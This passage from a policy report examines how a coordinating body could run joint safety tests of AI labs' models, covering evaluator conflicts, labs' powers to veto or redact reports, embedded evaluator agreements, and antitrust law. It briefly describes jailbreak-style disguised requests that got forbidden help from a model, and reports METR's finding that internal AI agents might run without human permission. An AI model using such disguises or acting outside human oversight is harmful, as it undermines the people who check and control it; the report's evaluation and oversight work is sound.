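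AEF-1 has another loophole, which matters more for tests of rival companies. It says the developer under evaluation must not control the evaluator, but has no such rule for the developer's competitors. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded evaluator at OpenAI in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the case shows a gap in the rule but does not prove bias.

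Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage over an evaluator, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Any disclosure rule would struggle to fix the access problem, because the pressure exists even if nobody mentions it. The multi-year access agreements that Nguyen and colleagues propose would do more to reduce this pressure.

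Other fields have stricter rules that a coordinating body could borrow. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant. American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Applied strictly to a joint test, these rules would bar a recent OpenAI employee from judging any model, because every model would come from either OpenAI or a competitor. Many of the most qualified people have worked for a lab, and a complete ban would exclude them. The body could instead let them build software and run tests, while people without such ties set the limits and rule on objections.

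Adan and colleagues raise a different problem, that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess. All 12 evaluation projects they studied in Africa depended on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits. A joint test repeated over many years would need an organisation with permanent staff, and short grants are a poor way to pay for one.

### Comparisons that need no permission

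Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test models already on sale, so no developer can withdraw its score. Comparisons made without developers' permission can also show how quickly open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use comparisons like this to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability spreads to models that no company can recall.

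Public access is much less useful for testing the safeguards and hidden abilities of closed models. When a publicly available model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. UK AISI can ask a developer to turn the filter off, but an ordinary customer can't. Customers also can't test a model before its release or study one that a company uses only internally, and they often can't read a model's full reasoning.

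Testing without consent also has practical risks, since a developer may suspend an account that keeps asking about explosives. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who probe models this way may lose access or face legal threats, and that some researchers have called for a legal "safe harbour" to protect them. A coordinating body could ask for the same protection in advance, even from labs that refused to give it anything more.

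The body could therefore publish two sets of results. The first would come from tests it ran through ordinary accounts on every leading model, whether or not the developer agreed. The second would come from tests without filters and include only labs that had signed the contract. If four of six labs signed, readers would still see basic results for all six, along with the names of the two that had declined the deeper tests. A lab that refused would lose some privacy and reputation but stay in the comparison.

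### Choosing a host

These hosts could also share the work. A law could require labs to take part, a government could pay, and an independent organisation could choose the tests and write the report. This would protect the testers from the labs' financial influence and from some political pressure, as long as the government could not cancel the funding after a report it disliked. Without such a law, UK AISI has the strongest record of the existing candidates, but another government can easily interrupt its work, as happened in September.

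| | Government institute | Independent evaluators | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | UK AISI can test some models before release and with filters off, if the developer agrees | Any model on sale, and more by agreement with each developer | Members' models, probably before release |
| **Compulsion** | None for the British and American institutes. The EU can demand access to models on its market | None | Contracts and expulsion, unless a law makes membership compulsory |
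| **Funding** | Taxes. CAISSI gets $10 million a year and UK AISI about eight times as much | Often grants and donations, which may be short-term | Members' fees, which could pay for large tests but give the labs influence |
| **Independence** | Independent of the labs' money but exposed to political pressure | No government or lab need be in charge, but staff, donors and future access can create conflicts | Weak, unless outsiders choose the tests and control the board |

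## Who would decide what is published, and when?

The coordinating body would have to decide what to publish and when, under rules that the developers accepted before testing began. Developers' agreements with individual evaluators leave more of the decision to the developer. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave up the right to block some outside reports, but both can still have confidential material removed, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay.

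### Four powers over an outside report

A developer with a veto can stop a report from being published. A right of redaction lets it remove passages or figures, a right of delay lets it postpone publication, and prior review lets it only read the report early and comment.

A veto does more damage in a joint report than in a report on one company, because one lab could suppress its rivals' results along with its own. If six labs each had a veto and independently had a 10% chance of using it, the report would be published about 53% of the time. A contract can give a company a veto without calling it one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract excerpts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI explained that it checked for confidentiality and accuracy, but a company that has to approve a report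 can also refuse. The excerpts also made the terms of the contract confidential.

Redaction can make a report incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. If a lab removes one score from a table, readers can't compare it with the others, and if it removes the number of attempts behind a score, they can't work out the margin of error.

If one lab's results are delayed, the results can't all be published together unless the other labs' results wait too. A long delay can also work like a veto. If a lab launches a model every 13 weeks, a 60-day delay takes up about two-thirds of the time that each model is the lab's latest.

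Letting a lab review findings before publication helps evaluators catch mistakes, but the lab can use the time to prepare a rebuttal, bring forward a launch or press for gentler wording. Evaluators can limit this by showing readers what changed. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research (METR, 2026). The original version agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The updated version covered the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix explained how the two versions differed.

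### The Reuters investigation, October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Both companies were preparing to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The safeguards under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second safeguard would be awkward for a coordinating body, which could not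 send the same embedded team to every lab.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

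The sources were anonymous and described negotiating positions, which can change. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it can block reports by new evaluators, and a coordinating body would be a new evaluator. Even METR, an established partner, did not always have a contractual right to publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. METR had started that work before the new terms and expected different terms for future reviews.

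### What the new agreements allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

A developer with a right to redact can still remove a great deal. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published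 a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Despite the redactions, METR published an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement, which makes the job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised a more serious problem.

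OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The details differ between evaluators.

Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish a model fault that an OpenAI researcher mentions in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such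 limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. A joint test of models already released would avoid this restriction.

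| Arrangement | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Any research publication, by withholding approval | Only what OpenAI approves |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How the redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
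| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's programme was much narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

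### METR's joint report on four companies

The closest precedent for joint publication is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

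METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

Participating companies had a right to withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information. A company that disliked its private report could have dropped out, and the public might never have known that it had taken part. A joint test would need to disclose every withdrawal.

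METR acknowledged other compromises. It challenged few redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend or not very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those choices may have helped get four competitors into one report, but the purpose of a joint test is to make comparisons. The central body would therefore need contracts that secured participation and access even after it published an embarrassing comparison.

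### Turning access into evidence

Giving evaluators more access would not by itself make the public better informed. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful, now that major companies have promised that access. When METR did its November assessment, for example, its staff saw extensive private data, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could not judge which was right.

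One answer is to make more of the evidence public. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

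There are also no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) when it hired Accenture as an evaluator.

A joint test could meet some of these demands more easily than an embedded assessment, because another evaluator could repeat the test. But if the body published only the scores, readers would have to trust it just as they now have to trust METR. The body should also publish its methods and some examples of passes and failures that are safe to share.

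### Good reasons to keep something back

Anthropic says it does not share everything about its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, but they justify withholding different information for different lengths of time.

A trade secret may remain valuable for years, and it can also be evidence of danger. For example, the speed at which AI improves a lab's research is useful for competitors to know, and METR was trying to assess it. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The overlap should cause less trouble in a joint test of models already on sale, because customers can already see their answers. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, a model's outputs are confidential only while the model is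 unreleased.

A weakness usually needs to stay secret only until the developer fixes it. Suppose testers discover that a certain phrase switches off a model's refusals. Publishing the phrase immediately would help attackers, but keeping it secret forever would prevent other developers from checking their own models. A common compromise in software security is to give the maker time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began a trial in which it announced that it had reported a flaw within a week of doing so, without explaining how the flaw worked.

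Some technical details will never be safe to publish. If a model correctly explains how to make a virus more contagious, the answer will be just as dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. The body could report that the model gave the answer and let a few qualified people check the transcript.

Confidential information can sometimes be protected without giving the developer control over publication. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A coordinating body could adopt similar rules and accept penalties for leaks, which would weaken a developer's argument that it should approve the report.

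### Three labs and a 60-day delay

In the earlier example of the invented labs A, B and C, the results are due on 12 April. C's model gave forbidden help for 72 of 400 disguised requests, or 18%. The test used 20 disguises with 20 requests each, and one disguise worked every time. C asks to postpone publication by 60 days, until 11 June, to repair the fault.

**Holding all the results** would keep publication synchronised and avoid singling out C. But customers of A and B would also have to wait, and any lab could delay everyone's bad news by finding a reason to postpone its own. The results would also go out of date. With each lab launching a model every 13 weeks, the chance of at least one launch during the delay would be about 96%.

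The body could publish the results for developers A and B on time and those for C later. Most readers would get their information sooner, but C would miss the first news coverage and could adapt its statement to the reaction. If the delay helped C, A and B would have good reason to ask for one next time. If the report said that C had asked for more time, readers might assume something worse than the truth.

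**The body could release every score but withhold the details.** The report would show C's 18% beside the scores of A and B. It would leave out the breakdown by disguise and any example that revealed which disguise worked. Attackers would learn that C's model had a weakness, which might encourage them to look for it, but they would not learn how to exploit it. This is usually the best choice because the body still publishes every score on the common date.

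Occasionally, publishing a score would reveal too much to attackers. If a test consisted of a single disguise, the test's name alone might tell them what to try. The body could then delay that test's scores for all three labs and publish the scores from the other four tests on time. Readers would get 12 of the 15 scores in April, with an explanation of the gap and a date for the other three.

C may not need another 60 days. If the testers told C about the weakness on 10 March, then by 12 April it would already have had 33 days to work on a repair. Sixty days from the warning would end on 9 May, so the body could withhold the details for 27 more days. Counting from the warning also gives a lab less reason to wait until the last week to ask.

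### Who checks the redactions?

C's request could be both justified and convenient. Nobody can reliably tell whether C would have asked for secrecy if its score had been good, so a reviewer should judge from the passage itself whether publishing it would cause harm.

Some evaluators already review redactions. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. At OpenAI, the complete version of Transluce's findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes about redactions. That committee is outside the company's management, but it belongs to one lab's foundation, so it could not referee a report on that lab's competitors.

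A joint test would need stricter rules. The ones below are inferred from these arrangements, and no lab has agreed to them:

- A lab could not redact a score, the number of attempts or the name of the model. The body could postpone a score only by postponing that test for every lab.
- Each cut would leave a visible gap, with the name of the lab that asked for it, the reason and a date for reconsidering it. A note might read: "Removed at C's request. Describes an unrepaired weakness. Review on 9 May."
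- A reviewer with no ties to the labs would see the original text and rule within a week. If the reviewer needed longer, the report would come out on time without the disputed passage.
- The report would give the number of redactions that each lab had requested and the number that the reviewer had refused.
- The body would publish a digital fingerprint of each removed passage, so that readers could check the text if it came out later.

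The third rule could encourage labs to dispute many passages just before the release, so the contract would also need an early deadline for requests. A qualified reviewer with no ties to any lab would be hard to find.

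## May competitors lawfully coordinate tests and publication?

Rival labs can probably agree to take the same tests and publish the results on the same day without breaking American or European competition law. An agreement to hold back models until they pass is much riskier, because it limits what the labs sell. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of agreement between AI developers.

### Agreements condemned outright and agreements judged by their effects

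A lab that raises its prices or delays a better model normally loses customers to its competitors. If all the labs agree to do the same thing, customers cannot switch to a better offer. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act therefore bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A coordinating body's rules for its members can break either law, so labs cannot avoid these laws just by setting up a separate organisation.

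Both provisions apply only when companies act together. Anthropic acted alone when it cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, but if several labs had agreed to do it, OpenAI could have called it a boycott.

American courts condemn some agreements "per se", which means that once a plaintiff proves that competitors fixed prices, divided up customers or limited output, the court will not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition, and the companies can answer that the agreement also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

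EU law similarly separates agreements that restrict competition "by object" from those that do so only by effect. Companies may try to defend either kind, but they must prove that the agreement improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Agreements on prices or output rarely meet all four conditions.

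A safety motive is a weak defence to an antitrust claim in the United States. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that companies cannot justify an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

### Taking the same tests

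Labs that take a common test remain free to build, price and sell whatever they like. The test also helps customers compare models, which benefits competition, so the labs would not need to rely on the argument that failed for the engineers.

Felstead, whose November 2025 paper is the most detailed study of antitrust law and safety cooperation between labs, thinks joint red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) is unlikely to raise serious concerns. If challenged, it would probably survive the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public-safety justifications do badly even under the rule of reason. But it discusses coordinated limits on releasing models, which are justified mainly by safety, and a common test has a better justification.

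The main danger is that competitors treat a common standard as a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. The companies had not fixed prices. AI labs would run a similar risk if they agreed that nobody would do more than the joint test required. The contract should say that each lab may run and publish other tests and make its model safer than the agreed standard requires.

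The Commission's guidelines on standards offer further protection. Under them, a standard normally raises no competition concerns if anyone in the market can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A body whose three largest members wrote the tests in private would fail the first two conditions.

### Publishing on the same day

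A shared publication date sets when readers see a report, not when customers can buy a model. If the report covers models already on sale, no lab has to delay a release.

The difference disappears if labs start to time their launches by the publication date. Suppose labs A, B and C plan to launch new models on 3, 10 and 24 May, and the body proposes to test all three and publish on 24 May. If A and B agree to wait for the report, their customers get the new models three weeks and two weeks late. A court could treat that as a limit on output, even though the contract covers only a report. The nine-step procedure avoids this problem because labs enter models already on sale and can launch new ones during the round.

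The ban on announcing scores early also needs care because it restricts advertising. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dental association's advertising rules without examining their effects more fully. A ban that covers only scores from the joint test and lasts only until the report comes out should be much easier to defend than one that stops labs from advertising results from their own tests.

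### Holding back a model until it passes

An agreement not to release a model until it passes reduces the number of products on the market, at least for a while. Courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright. Felstead applies this rule to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

| Version | Felstead's view of the American law |
|---|---|
| Each lab pauses voluntarily | Little risk, provided there is no open or implied agreement |
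| Labs sign a pausing agreement | Considerable risk of condemnation outright |
| Each lab signs with the same auditor | Still resembles a joint limit on output, but the labs would have an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

The version with an auditor is risky because one lab's failure would also stop its competitors' work. Felstead thinks independent, objective tests would help the labs argue that a court should examine the effects. The argument relies on an analogy to college football, where the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other without common rules. The analogy is weak for a pause, since labs already sell models without one, but it works better for a joint report, because comparing models fairly requires common rules.

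Even under the rule of reason, a plaintiff could point to a less restrictive alternative. The body could publish the failure and let each lab decide for itself whether to release the model. This would be less effective if a lab released a dangerous model anyway, but forcing the lab to stop would require powers backed by statute, like FINRA's.

Customers have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action in California, arguing that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of a subscription (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal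 agreement*, 2026). The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

The subscribers will have to prove that the executives made a commitment to each other and did not just express the same opinion. Although the lawsuit is not about testing, it shows that labs can face a claim within days, whatever the government thinks of their plan.

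### What the body may tell its members

Competitors can also break the law by exchanging information that helps them avoid competing. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples. A joint test could expose both. For example, a lab that books testing time for an unreleased model reveals roughly when it will launch.

Competitors that share information through an independent intermediary still face antitrust risk. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed data from meat producers and sent reports back to them. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, these reports allegedly helped the producers raise prices and cut output, and the case ended in a settlement. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the DOJ recently filed statements in two private cases about a benchmarking service,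 one of which concerns turkey producers.

A joint AI report differs from the Agri Stats reports because customers would see it at the same time as competitors, and because it would contain safety scores rather than prices. The body's private files pose a greater legal risk than the report. The body should not collect prices, customer lists or sales forecasts, and it should not share a lab's launch dates or the abilities of its unreleased models with other labs. The rule described earlier, that no lab sees a rival's scores before publication, would reduce the legal risk as well as the opportunities for manipulation.

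### When a certificate shuts out a competitor

Refusing to certify a product can keep it off the market, while a bad score informs customers. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had unfairly tested its heater and refused it a seal of approval. It also alleged that gas companies then would not supply gas to homes using the heater. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. The AI equivalent would be an agreement among cloud companies not to host any model without the body's certificate. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud businesses and also develop AI models.

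Competitors can also take control of the vote. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won 394 to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the company had no immunity for what it did inside a private association.

One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a "long history" of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" therefore points to a legal risk for the Standards Authority as well as a political one. The Authority could reduce the legal risk by testing any developer on the same published terms, giving written reasons for a failure and having people with no ties to a lab hear appeals. It could avoid most of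 that risk by publishing scores without issuing certificates.

### Protection under current American law

A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the customer's loss. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit this to the actual loss. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason.

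Felstead thinks the Act probably covers labs that design and test red-teaming methods together. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it would not protect a joint pause. It might not protect the ban on early announcements either. Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to a specific safety trigger.

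A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to standards organisations that have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The protection also covers these organisations when they check products against a standard, but it does not extend to the companies taking part. A coordinating body might therefore qualify while the labs that joined it could still face triple damages.

Labs can also describe their plan to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter. The DOJ may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead found no sign that a lab had asked for a letter and suggests that labs may fear the DOJ would decline to say, which would leave them no safer and might attract an investigation. A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs, and the DOJ could later change its mind.

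Just Security considers both routes unsuitable for urgent security problems, because engineers often need to talk before anyone can draft a contract, and a review can take months. Neither objection applies to a joint test, which needs a contract anyway and is planned well in advance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The labs could request a letter on common tests and publication before they sign, and leave out any joint pause.

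General guidance would make coordination easier, but there has been a gap since December 2024, when the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In those guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most ventures whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, a limit the leading labs would easily exceed. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 (Amato, 2026, *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for AI safety work. In November, most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey still saw a need for guidance.

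None of these American protections applies in Europe. The EU exempts some joint research automatically, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Labs above that limit would have to assess the agreement themselves or ask the Commission for informal guidance.

### The proposed exemption

Felstead also supports an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about hacking. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in both houses of Congress on 23 July 2026, would do this for AI by letting companies share information about listed AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they notified the DOJ first. They would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret.

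The labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. A public comparison might not meet the second condition, because it also helps customers choose a product and gives the winners something to advertise. The list of risks also covers less than a good joint test would. It includes biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control, but not models' endorsement of users' delusions.

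The bill's sentence stating that it does not permit boycotts applies only to sharing information. The part on limiting releases has no such sentence and does not say that companies may limit only their own models. Labs could therefore argue that this part allows them to agree to keep an outsider's uncertified model off their cloud services, as long as their only purpose is to reduce a listed risk.

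Under the July bill, the government could still ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave enforcers more control. It required notice to the FTC as well as the DOJ, and either agency could remove the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

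Just Security's article, written by people who helped develop the bill, offers evidence that fear of antitrust law affects how companies behave. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation by Chinese companies, and had not discussed how to counter it. This testimony is a good argument for clearer rules on sharing information, but it is weaker evidence that antitrust fears prevent joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and four companies later took part in METR's joint report.

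The exemption has powerful critics. After Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies work together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption when surveyed, though the question was about slowing the release of new capabilities, not testing.

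Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 but were still pursuing separate legislation in July. Labs that delayed a joint test until they had this exemption could wait years for permission they probably do not need.
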